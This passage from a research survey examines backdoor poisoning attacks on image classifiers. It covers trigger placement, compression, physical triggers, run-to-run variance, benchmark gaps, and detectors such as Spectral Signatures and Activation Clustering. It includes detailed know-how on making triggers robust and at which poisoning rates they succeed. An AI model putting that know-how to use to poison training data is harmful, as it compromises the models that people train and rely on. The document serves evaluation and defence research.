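Varied placement removes this ambiguity, because the narrow rule no longer fits all the poisoned images. Data augmentation can have the same effect, but only if the patch is added first. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a 3×3 patch in its bottom right corner. A common form of augmentation pads the image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32×32 window. About 31% of the possible windows contain the whole patch, and about 40% contain none of it. The patch appears in many positions during training, which should make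 the backdoor less dependent on position. But many mislabelled images end up with no trigger, which should make the backdoor harder to learn. If the training program crops the image before adding the patch, the patch always covers the same pixels. A paper should therefore report the order of these two steps.

### Small changes to a 3×3 patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues stamped the patch after augmentation, so its position never varied. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey 3×3 square in the bottom right corner and a poisoning rate of 25%. ASR was 100% with the patch in its training position, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

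They also changed the brightness of the patch's grey pixels, which was 128 out of 255 in training. Darker pixels sharply reduced ASR but brighter ones didn't, so the network evidently didn't need the exact shade of grey. Darkening the grey pixels makes the pattern fade into a plain black square, while brightening them increases its contrast.

In further experiments, they used a black and white patch and changed the whole test image. These are the results for ResNet-34.

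| Change to the test images | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 100 |
| Left-right flip | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad at random | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| Random brightness shift, largest setting | 93.4 | 100 |
| Random hue shift, largest setting | 88.5 | 100 |
| Random noise, largest setting | 36.4 | 100 |

Flipping the image almost eliminated the response to the trigger and barely affected clean accuracy, while changes to colour and brightness left ASR at 100%. In a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same after flipping, ASR was 98.7% before the flip and 98.8% after it. The flip therefore seems to defeat the corner patch by moving it, rather than by disturbing the network in some other way.

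The brightness result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding about darker patches. The earlier test darkened only the patch, whereas a random brightness shift changes the patch and its surroundings together, brightening some images and darkening others.

Li, Zhai and colleagues then trained new models, randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. ASR for the patch was now 100% on unchanged, flipped and shrunken test images, for both networks. However, the training images had shrunk by at most four pixels, and ASR fell sharply when the test images shrank by more. For the clean-label attack, which used fewer poisoned images, the new training lowered ASR on unchanged test images from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19.

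Shrinking and padding can also introduce a second trigger by accident. If only the poisoned images have black edges, the network can learn to associate black edges with the target class. When Li, Zhai and colleagues tested the new models on flipped and shrunken images, they avoided this by transforming the clean training images too.

The sharp drop after a shift of two or three pixels probably overstates how fragile a backdoor is when the attacker only contributes data. Such an attacker stamps the images before the victim augments them, and the augmentation then moves the patch around. The models trained on randomly transformed poison are closer to that situation, although their attacker chose the transformations.

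Studies of object detection have also paid little attention to trigger position. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) report in *BadDet+* that earlier work tested each attack with the trigger in a single position, such as the top left or the centre of the object. They added random placement. For one earlier attack on a traffic-sign detector, ASR was 93.3% with fixed positions and 84.9% with random ones. Because they used random placement in both training and testing, this comparison doesn't show how a model trained with the patch in one position would respond to it in another.

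### Compressing the image

Lossy compression shrinks image files by discarding detail that people hardly notice, so it may remove a faint trigger made of fine detail, while a bold patch may survive. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared three triggers: random noise over the image, a visible logo reading "TEST", and a pattern derived from a network's neurons. They trained ordinary backdoored models and then compressed the triggered test images in three formats, using a quality setting of 50 for JPEG and WebP.

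| Dataset and trigger | No compression (%) | JPEG (%) | JPEG 2000 (%) | WebP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 99.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, neuron pattern | 100 | 54.7 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| Faces, noise | 100 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Faces, logo | 99.8 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Faces, neuron pattern | 99.8 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.3 |

Compression lowered the ASR to less than 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, though the paper's abstract presents this as the result for a common backdoor attack. The logo, the closest of the three triggers to a patch, lost about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on faces. The face images are 224 pixels wide and the CIFAR-10 images only 32, so the logo can probably lose more detail on faces and still work. Xue and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on compressed images, so some of the 14-point drop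 may come from compression damaging small images in general.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, studied the effect of compressing a poisoned dataset before the victim trains on it. Their ASR therefore reflects how compression affects both learning the trigger and activating it, whereas Xue and colleagues' test isolates the effect on activation. Their compression results include no fixed-patch triggers, and BadNets appears only in side comparisons of visibility and defences. The table shows ASR for three nearly invisible triggers, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three codecs (compression methods) are neural networks.

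| Codec | FTrojan, faint frequency pattern (%) | WaNet, warping (%) | BppAttack, fewer colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.8 | 73.3 | 43.9 |
| JPEG 2000 | 12.4 | 75.1 | 48.3 |
| BPG | 13.1 | 77.0 | 45.0 |
| Mbt-2018 | 12.5 | 77.6 | 44.2 |
| Cheng-2020 | 11.9 | 77.3 | 43.7 |
| ELIC | 12.6 | 78.3 | 46.7 |

ASR varied little between codecs here, but sometimes varied a lot between classifiers. Under JPEG, WaNet's ASR was 73.3% on ResNet-18 but 17.4% on MobileNetV2, a smaller network. Two clean-label attacks on traffic signs, SAA and Narcissus, had ASRs of 10.0% and 17.3% with the Mbt-2018 codec. Li, Chen and Chen attribute the failures to the loss of fine detail, which many invisible triggers depend on. That explanation gives little reason to expect the same failures with a high-contrast square.

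Their tables leave the clean models' ASR blank, which makes the lower figures hard to interpret. On CelebA, a set of face photographs that they divide into eight classes, FTrojan and BppAttack have an ASR of around 30% with every codec. That could reflect a weakened backdoor or just the share of images that a clean model would also assign to the target class.

### Real objects in front of a camera

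In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested physical triggers on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, including 2,670 with a trigger. The seven triggers were dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They fine-tuned three networks already trained to recognise other faces. The table shows results at a poisoning rate of 25%. For the earrings, it gives the mean and standard deviation over ten target people.

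| Network | ASR, range of means for the six other triggers (%) | ASR, earrings (%) | Clean accuracy, earrings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98–100 | 69 ± 4 | 92 ± 3 |
| ResNet50 | 95–100 | 58 ± 4 | 89 ± 3 |
| DenseNet | 81–98 | 85 ± 2 | 63 ± 5 |

The 69% in the paper's discussion of earrings is for VGG16, and the lowest figure is 58%, for ResNet50. Wenger and colleagues say every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but white tape on DenseNet averaged 81%. The baseline without a trigger was about 10%, as expected with ten people if the test included the target person's own photographs.

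They also varied the poisoning rate from zero to 40% on VGG16. For the six other triggers, ASR rose quickly and levelled off at 98% or more. For the earrings, ASR reached only about 80% at the highest poisoning rate, and by then clean accuracy had dropped to about 75%.

Wenger and colleagues attribute this to earrings being off the face, which the networks use to identify people. To test that explanation, they digitally moved triggers and trained new VGG16 models for each position. Earrings in the middle of the face reached 99%, while a bandana and sunglasses moved to the neck fell to 72% and 81%. The test therefore shows where a trigger is easy to learn, but not what happens when a trigger moves after training.

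The explanation fits the DenseNet results less well. Sunglasses on the neck had an ASR of 100% and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy was only 82% and 64%. Wenger and colleagues found that models with off-face triggers tend to mistake ordinary photographs for the target person, apparently because they have learned facial features from the poisoned images instead of the trigger. The same problem may inflate the 85% ASR for earrings on DenseNet, since those models misclassified 37% of the photographs without a trigger.

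Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, to imitate faults in a camera or its software. They did not retrain the models. ASR stayed high for the bandana and sunglasses, even where clean accuracy fell noticeably. For some smaller triggers, ASR and clean accuracy fell together. In a separate test with video of people wearing the bandana, the model classified 95% of the frames as the target person.

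These backdoors tolerate far more variation than the 3×3 patch of Li, Zhai and colleagues, probably because their training data was more varied. The objects appeared in many settings, and augmentation flipped, shifted and rotated the photographs. Li, Zhai and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they photographed a few printed CIFAR-10 images from near and far. In their examples, the ordinary backdoor failed and the one trained with random transformations worked, but they report no success rate.

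Wider tolerance has a drawback for the attacker because other objects may also activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers with 26 common accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. Three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The correctly labelled glasses had evidently kept the network from associating all eyewear with the target person.

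### Separating backdoor failure from general damage

A change to an image can lower ASR by making the image harder to classify, with or without the trigger. *FIGhost* (2025), which puts triggers on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, reports that ASR falls at long distances because the sign is too small in the picture for accurate predictions. A clean model would also have trouble with that sign. Making images less clear can also raise ASR, if the model starts to assign unclear images to the target class.

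The evaluator therefore needs to measure clean accuracy and test a clean control model under the same change. Suppose the target class is "cat" and we test 9,000 CIFAR-10 images from other classes after shifting the patch by three pixels or adding heavy noise to the whole image. The numbers below are invented.

| Measurement | No change | Patch shifted | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model without the patch | 94% | 94% | 50% |
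| Control: plain images sent to "cat" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Control: stamped images sent to "cat" | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Poisoned model: plain images sent to "cat" | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Poisoned model: stamped images sent to "cat" (ASR) | 99% | 40% | 45% |

The shift and the noise seem to weaken the backdoor about equally. Subtracting the rates for plain images and for the control, as in the two-model comparison, hardly changes this:

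$$\text{shift: } (40-0.7)-(0.6-0.5)=39.2 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{noise: } (45-5)-(5-5)=40 \text{ points}$$

Accuracy is unchanged after the shift, so the lower attack success rate (ASR) must come from the trigger. With noise, both models misclassify half of the images without the patch. Suppose most of these errors are images that both models now classify as frogs, with or without the patch.

To correct for this, the evaluator can count only the images that both models still classify correctly when the change is applied without the patch. Suppose 8,300 images qualify for the shift, and the poisoned model labels 3,240 of them "cat" when they have the shifted patch. For the noise, 4,000 images qualify, and the poisoned model labels 3,600 of them "cat".

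$$\frac{3{,}240}{8{,}300}\approx 39\% \qquad\qquad \frac{3{,}600}{4{,}000}=90\%$$

The backdoor still works on 90% of the images that remain recognisable in the noise, so most of the fall in ASR from 99% to 45% happened because the noise made images harder to recognise in general. The shift, however, disabled the trigger on most images. The corrected figure should be reported alongside the ordinary ASR, because the images that remain recognisable in heavy noise are unusually easy ones and an attacker in those conditions would still succeed only 45% of the time.

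In the noise experiment by Li, Zhai and colleagues, ASR may instead overstate the trigger's effect. ASR stayed at 100% while clean accuracy fell to 36.4%, so the model may have labelled some of the noisy images "deer", the target class, even without the trigger. At that accuracy, it misclassifies 6,360 of the 10,000 test images. Even if all of these were non-deer images labelled "deer", they would make up 71% of the 9,000 non-target images. The trigger therefore accounts for at least 29 of the 100 percentage points, and probably many more. Measuring how often the model labels noisy non-deer images "deer" without the patch would have given the actual figure.

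## Repeating training runs and finding the untested conditions

An ASR of 90% on 9,000 triggered images has two sources of sampling error. A different 9,000 images would give a slightly different count, and training again with another seed would produce a different network.

The first kind of error is easy to calculate. For an ASR of p on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

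which is 0.32 percentage points here, so a 95% interval extends about 0.6 points either way. This interval applies to one trained model. It doesn't cover the next model that someone trains on the same poisoned data, which may have an ASR of 99% or 30%.

To measure the second kind of error, the evaluator trains R models and looks at how much their ASRs differ. If τ is the standard deviation of ASR across retrained models, the variance of the average is at most

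$$\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Suppose τ is 10 points and the evaluator trains five models. The standard error of the average is 4.48 points with 9,000 test images and 4.47 points with 90,000, so the extra images barely help. Training 20 models instead lowers the standard error to 2.26 points. If the evaluator trains only five, τ also has to be estimated from those five models, which widens the 95% interval to about 12 points either way.

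### Training the same attack again

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* trained each of its main configurations once, with class 0 as the target. It also retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more seeds each, using ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning rate. ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for the BadNets patch, a blended picture and BppAttack. For WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of the five runs produced a noticeably weaker backdoor. Sampling error for the weakest run is only about one point either way, which is too small to explain that range.

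The main table lists WaNet at 98.5%. A different seed could have given 63.6%, and readers would probably have concluded that warping is a mediocre attack.

The researchers then changed the target class to 1 and to 2, and ASR changed by less than one point for all four attacks. The target class may still matter in other settings. Three of the attacks were at or near 100% ASR, which left little room for differences, and Truong and colleagues found that some targets were harder than others when ASR was lower.

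The researchers also retrained Adap-Patch, whose ASR on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 92.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% to 30.1% at 5%. The high ASR at 0.3% was repeatable. Of 15 total runs at that rate, over three target classes, 13 reached at least 80%, and the lowest was 71.5%.

They trained the 5% configuration only once on ResNet18, but its ASR was also low on the two other architectures, at 28.7% and 23.4%. If neither the rate nor the architecture affected ASR, the three 5% results would be the lowest of the 18 by chance only once in 816 cases. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison can't completely separate the effect of the rate from that of the architecture. It is still unclear why more poison would weaken this attack on CIFAR-10. The opposite pattern on CIFAR-100 comes from single runs.

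The best evidence on the BadNets patch at low poisoning rates comes from the benchmark BackdoorBench. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with five seeds at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.1% (50 images). They describe the standard deviations as small, with a few exceptions in models with a defence. One exception is Neural Cleanse, a defence that has to detect the backdoor before it can remove it. It detected the backdoor in some runs but not in others, so ASR was either low or high, and an average would not represent either outcome.

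Single runs can also mislead about how learning depends on the number of poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models, first trained one model for each of six poison counts. Attack success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. There may be a sharp threshold between those counts, or the chance that a run learns the backdoor may rise gradually, and the run with 10 happened to fail while the run with 25 happened to succeed. One seed per count can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers then ran a finer sweep with several seeds.

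In that study, each seed fixed the choice of poisoned examples, the initial weights and the data order together. This is fine for measuring the total variation, but an evaluator has to vary the three separately to find out which of them causes it.

### An average of 82% over 24 runs

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) varied much more than the seed. Its attack is clean-label, and the patch never appears in the training data. The attacker changes each pixel value in a poisoned image by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale. An algorithm chooses these changes so that training on the altered images moves the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on patched images with the target label would. At test time, adding an 8×8 patch to an image from one source class activates the backdoor.

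ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.05 ± 5.80% over 24 runs. Each run used a new random patch, a new pair of source and target classes, newly made poison and a newly trained network.

The 5.80 is a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. The spread of the individual runs is much larger:

$$5.80\times\sqrt{24}\approx 28\ \text{points}$$

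Few runs may have fallen between 76% and 88%, where someone who took the 5.80 for a standard deviation would expect most of them. No run can exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 28 points around an average of 82% requires some runs far below the average. As a hypothetical example, 18 runs at 98% and 6 at 34% would give almost exactly the published figures. Souri and colleagues do report that the attack exceeded 95% in most trials of their main experiment, and that it worked on almost all patched images in some trials and on few in others.

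They attribute much of the variation to the choice of classes, since a large object can dominate the image even with a patch on it. That is plausible, but the classes, patch, poison and seed all changed together, so the 28 points can't be attributed to any one of them. Six class pairs with four seeds each would also take 24 runs, and would show how much ASR varies between pairs and how much it varies between seeds of the same pair. In the seed check of *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, only the seed changed, so the 36-point range for WaNet is due to the seed.

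Run-to-run variation this large makes it hard to compare settings. On ImageNet, the ASR of Souri and colleagues' attack rose from 38.0% to 44.0% to 50.5% as the patch widened from 25 to 30 to 45 pixels. The standard error for the middle size is 6.73 points. If the other two are similar, the 12.5-point gap between the smallest and largest patches has a standard error of about 9.5, so the data are compatible with patch size having no effect. The evidence that patch position matters is stronger. On CIFAR-10, a basic version of the attack reached 19.25 ± 3.01% with the patch fixed in one corner and 33.95 ± 4.57% with random positions, a gap of 14.7 points with a standard error of about 5.5.

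### How many runs it takes to rule out failures

A study that repeats its training should publish each run's ASR and clean accuracy side by side. With five or ten runs per setting, this takes one extra line in a table. If space is short, the study should at least give the average, the standard deviation, the lowest result and the share of runs above a stated threshold. It also needs to specify whether the number after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error, since papers use both.

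Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results and set it well above the clean control's score. The share of runs above the threshold shows how many produced a working backdoor, which readers can't tell from an average such as Corallo and colleagues' 59.9%.

Even a perfect record is weak evidence when there are few runs. If a share q of all training runs fails, the chance of seeing no failure in R independent runs is (1 − q)^R. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

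$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/R}$$

| Runs, none of which failed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Five successful runs are therefore compatible with an attack that fails almost half the time. This uncertainty matters to an attacker who needs the backdoor to work in the one network the victim trains, and to a defender who wants to know how often the attack would fail on its own.

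The ranges are also wide when some runs fail. With WaNet, two of five runs were weak, which is compatible with a long-run share of weak runs anywhere from 5% to 85%. With Adap-Patch, two of 15 runs fell below 80%, which narrows the range to between 2% and 40%. These ranges account only for what changed between the runs, so twenty successful seeds on CIFAR-10 can't be used to estimate how often failures occur on traffic signs.

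### What three benchmarks fixed and left out

Different papers use different patches, networks and training settings, so their runs can't easily be pooled to get a larger sample. Three benchmarks tried to solve this by testing many attacks under common conditions. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested 8 attacks and 12 defences, mostly for an attacker who trains a network and passes it on. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared clean-label attacks, both backdoor attacks and attacks that target single images without a trigger. BackdoorBench is the largest, and its 2024 version (Wu and colleagues) includes 20 attacks and 32 defences.

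The first version of BackdoorBench used the seed 0 for all its 8,000 evaluations so that anyone who reruns the code gets the same numbers, but this doesn't show what another seed would give. The evaluations also involve far fewer than 8,000 backdoors, because each attack setting is counted under 10 defence settings, one of which is no defence. The 8 attacks, 5 poisoning rates, 4 datasets and 5 networks give at most 800 different attack settings, 100 of them for the BadNets patch.

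Pang and colleagues trained ten models per setting and tested each on 100 triggered images. At an ASR of 90%, 100 images give a standard error of 3 points for one model. They were still right to put their effort into more models rather than more test images, but they report only averages, so readers can't see how much the ten models differed.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test, each with a randomly chosen target image and base class (the class whose images the attacker alters), and scored each trial as a success or a failure. Under conditions close to those of the original paper, one clean-label backdoor attack succeeded in 86% of trials. This could mean 86 of 100 trained models had a perfect backdoor, or all 100 had a backdoor that worked on 86% of images. Running each model on all the triggered test images would have distinguished the two with almost no extra computation.

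In their standard test on CIFAR-10, that same attack succeeded in only 1% of trials, and the success rate of another backdoor attack, which hides its trigger during training, fell from 69% to 2.67%. The standard test allows only small changes to the poisoned images (at most 8 of 255 brightness levels), uses ordinary data augmentation, and trains common networks from scratch. Because all of these conditions changed at once, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, although in separate tests augmentation and smaller changes each weakened every attack.

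The Tiny ImageNet experiments that trained from scratch used only 25 trials, to save computing time, and neither backdoor attack succeeded in any of them. By the formula above, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%.

The benchmarks' findings on patch size also conflict. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a strong correlation between patch size and attack success, as did Abad and colleagues for dirty-label attacks. Wu and colleagues used a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner and deliberately left out a detailed study of size and position, but in a partial check, larger squares made the attack stronger. Pang and colleagues concluded that size has a limited impact, because the ASR of most attacks rose by less than 10% between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels.

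Differences in the experimental settings may explain the disagreement. In Pang and colleagues' size test, the patches were 80% transparent, and the attacker controlled the training and could adjust its length to keep the loss of clean accuracy below 3%, which someone who only contributes images cannot do. Pang and colleagues also found ResNet the most vulnerable architecture and VGG the least, whereas VGG learned the patch most readily in Abad and colleagues' experiments, which retrained only part of each network.

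Their low scores also need careful interpretation. One attack that works by recognising the trigger exactly had an ASR of 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100. A model that ignores the trigger would have almost exactly these scores when the test images include the target class, so the attack probably failed completely on both datasets.

BackdoorBench's comparison of datasets can mislead in a similar way. The BadNets patch did worse on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the first two datasets being more complex. It did better again on Tiny ImageNet, but they used a larger patch there, so that result mixes the effect of the dataset with the effect of patch size.

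### Which conditions studies have varied

The table lists nine studies and the conditions they varied for trigger-based attacks on image classifiers. Each number is how many values a study tested, and a dash means the study reported no variation.

| Study | Poisoning rates | Patch sizes | Positions in training | Architectures | Runs per setting | Changes to test images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
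| Abad and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* | 2 | – | – | 3 | 1, or 5 in the seed check | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | partial check | – | 6 | 1, or 5 in the sweep of rates | strength of a blended trigger | – |
| Pang and colleagues | for one comparison | 4 | – | 3 | 10 | – | – |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | – | several | – | 3 on CIFAR-10 | 100 single-image trials | flips, for attacks without a trigger | – |
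| Souri and colleagues | 5 | 3 on ImageNet | fixed and random | 3 | 24 with random patches | – | – |
| Khan and Abusaqer | 3 | – | – | 3, none of them neural | 1 | – | – |
| Li, Zhai and colleagues | – | – | fixed and random | 2 | – | shifts, flips, colour, noise | a few |
| Wenger and colleagues | several | – | several | 3 | 10 target people | blur, compression, noise | yes |

The nine studies in this table come from a shallow search, which consisted of two searches of the preprint server arXiv, plus well-known benchmarks and the studies discussed in earlier sections. It didn't cover the TrojAI programme's technical reports, and other work may already fill gaps in the table.

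Abad and colleagues come closest to testing a full grid of conditions, but they used only pre-trained networks and poisoning rates of at least 0.5%, and they tested the trigger only as it appeared in training.

The studies that carefully vary the poison test the patch unchanged, and those that change the test images mostly use a great deal of poison. This is the most important gap in the table. Li, Zhai and colleagues, for example, tested shifted patches on networks trained with 12,500 poisoned images. None of the nine studies shows whether a backdoor learned from 50 images is more or less sensitive to such a shift. It could be more sensitive, because a network that has barely learned the trigger may respond only to an exact copy. It could also be less sensitive, because the network may not have had enough examples to learn the exact position.

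None of them reports how tolerance to changed test images varies between seeds, either. When every poisoned image has the patch in the same place, the seed could determine whether a network responds to the patch only there, and the standard test would not detect this.

Real photographs are the least explored condition. Wenger and colleagues used objects such as sunglasses and tape as triggers. No study in the table tested photographs of printed patches in several sizes, or tested the same photographs on many retrained networks.

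BackdoorBench includes one useful test of a changed trigger, where the trigger is a picture blended into the whole image. Networks trained with a faint version also responded to a stronger one, but networks trained with a strong version didn't respond easily to a fainter one. Networks may also respond less easily to a patch when a camera or compression program weakens its contrast, but that needs its own test.

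None of the nine studies tests a dirty-label patch in an ordinary classifier by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend. They conclude that a percentage isn't enough to compare attacks. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images fixed, but in models trained on images with captions. They found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million, while 75 pairs worked well up to a million and less well beyond that.

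### A grid of 180 trainings

A small team could fill several of these gaps with one experiment on CIFAR-10. It would combine three poisoning rates, three patch sizes and two architectures, with ten seeds for each combination:

$$3\times 3\times 2\times 10=180\ \text{trainings}$$

The poisoning rates have to be low enough for some runs to fail. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reported an ASR of 100% with a BadNets patch on 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images, so 10, 25 and 100 poisoned images might be a reasonable first guess. A pilot with a dozen single runs would show whether ASR is climbing over this range. Patches of 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels would match the range of sizes in Pang and colleagues' benchmark, but the patches should be solid. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both trained from scratch, would cover two very different designs.

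The clean controls add 20 training runs, one for each architecture and seed. The same controls can be used for every poisoning rate and patch size because clean training data contain no patch. Using the same ten seeds in every combination makes comparisons more precise if the attack generally works better with some seeds than others.

With the pilot, this comes to 212 trainings. Assuming one training takes half an hour on a single GPU and a GPU costs $2 an hour, the whole grid takes 106 GPU-hours and costs $212. Larger images or networks could easily cost a hundred times as much. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, and at that rate the 212 trainings would take about 21,200 GPU-hours.

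Once a model is trained, testing it under new conditions takes little extra compute. A training run with 100 passes through 50,000 images processes 5 million images. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it, so the run is equivalent to about 15 million classifications. Testing the model under 20 conditions, such as shifts, flips, and several levels of JPEG compression and brightness, takes 400,000 classifications if each condition uses 10,000 stamped and 10,000 plain images. That is less than 3% of the compute used to train it. Taking photographs requires human time, but the team needs only one set for each patch size and can test every model on it.

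Changes to the training data, by contrast, require new models. Also training with the patch at random positions would double the number of trainings from 180 to 360. This would be a good second step, since random placement helped the attack in Souri and colleagues' experiments, and Carlini and Terzis found it orders of magnitude more effective.

Ten seeds per combination are enough to find large effects. If ASR has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Comparing two patch sizes across all rates and architectures uses 60 runs per size and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Ten runs are too few to show that failures are rare in any one combination, because ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. If one combination is especially important, the team can train it another 49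 times. If all 59 runs succeed, the failure rate is below 5% at 95% confidence.

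## How trigger detectors work and how they are scored

Researchers use "detection" for four tasks: looking for poisoned images in a training set, for triggers on images that users submit to a trained classifier, for a backdoor in a model, or for the trigger itself. Each task needs its own test set and score.

| Question | What the test set contains | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Which training images are poisoned? | A training set in which the evaluator knows every altered image | Share of poisoned images flagged, share of clean images flagged |
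| Which incoming images carry a trigger? | Held-out images with and without the trigger | The same two shares, counted over incoming images |
| Does this model have a backdoor? | Many trained models, some clean and some backdoored | The same two shares, counted over models |
| What does the trigger look like? | Backdoored models whose triggers the evaluator knows | Overlap and similarity with the real trigger, and the recovered trigger's own ASR |

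A test's sample size depends on the question being asked. Ten thousand stamped images from one model are a large sample for the second question but count as only one observation for the third.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* covers ten defences, whose results can't all go into one ranking because they answer different questions. They produce three kinds of output: the size of a recovered trigger, a score for flagged images, and the attack success rate (ASR) after repair. The paper also warns that a backdoor missed by one defence may still have left traces that another method could find.

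### Spectral Signatures

After dirty-label poisoning, the target class contains two groups, such as real birds and patch-stamped planes labelled "bird". The network needs the patch to classify the planes as birds, so it should represent the patch strongly. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this strong representation to find the planes.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
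2. Take all the images with one label and record each image's representation R(x), the list of numbers that a late layer computes for it.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class from each.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
5. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other class, and retrain from scratch.

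The score in step 5 is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the two groups lie far apart, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one to the other, and the smaller group ends up far from the average. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups when

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

where the two μ are the group averages, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and α is the poisoned share of the class. At 5% poison the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and at 0.5% about 35σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants. Still, it suggests that small amounts of poison are harder to find.

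They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with small triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L), adding 250 or 500 stamped images from one class to the 5,000 images of another. When ASR was at least 97% before the removal step, that step left at most four poisoned images. The method missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker. In one run with 250 stamped planes labelled "bird", ASR was only 74.2%, and 57 of the planes stayed in the data. Retraining still brought ASR down to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean control.

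Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, describe the same dependence on backdoor strength. After they weakened a backdoor by adding "cover samples", which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, the poisoned images no longer stood apart from the clean ones.

Tran and colleagues scored their method by the number of poisoned images left and by ASR after retraining. Neither score includes the number of clean images the method removes. The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class because the defender doesn't know which one is the target. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so at least 93% are clean.

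Wrongly flagging clean images does little harm when the goal is to clean a dataset, and clean accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93% after retraining. It would be a serious problem if someone used the flags to accuse a contributor of poisoning. The method also removes 3,750 images from a dataset with no poison, so it can't be used to determine whether an attack took place.

### Activation Clustering

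Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also look for two groups within a class, but add a step to decide whether one group is poison.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. Separate the activations by class and compress each list to ten numbers, using independent component analysis.
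3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and keeps adjusting the centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The fourth step is needed because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

*Reclassification* trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster. If the images are clean, the new network should give most of them the label they already have. If they are stamped stop signs labelled "speed limit", it should classify most of them as stop signs. The score is the number of images that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, and a score below 1 means poison. In the published tests on images, poisoned clusters scored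 at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. The drawback is the computation needed to train another network.

*Relative size* flags a cluster that makes up less than a set share of its class. Clean classes often split roughly in half, but some split 70 to 30, so a threshold above 30% would flag some clean data.

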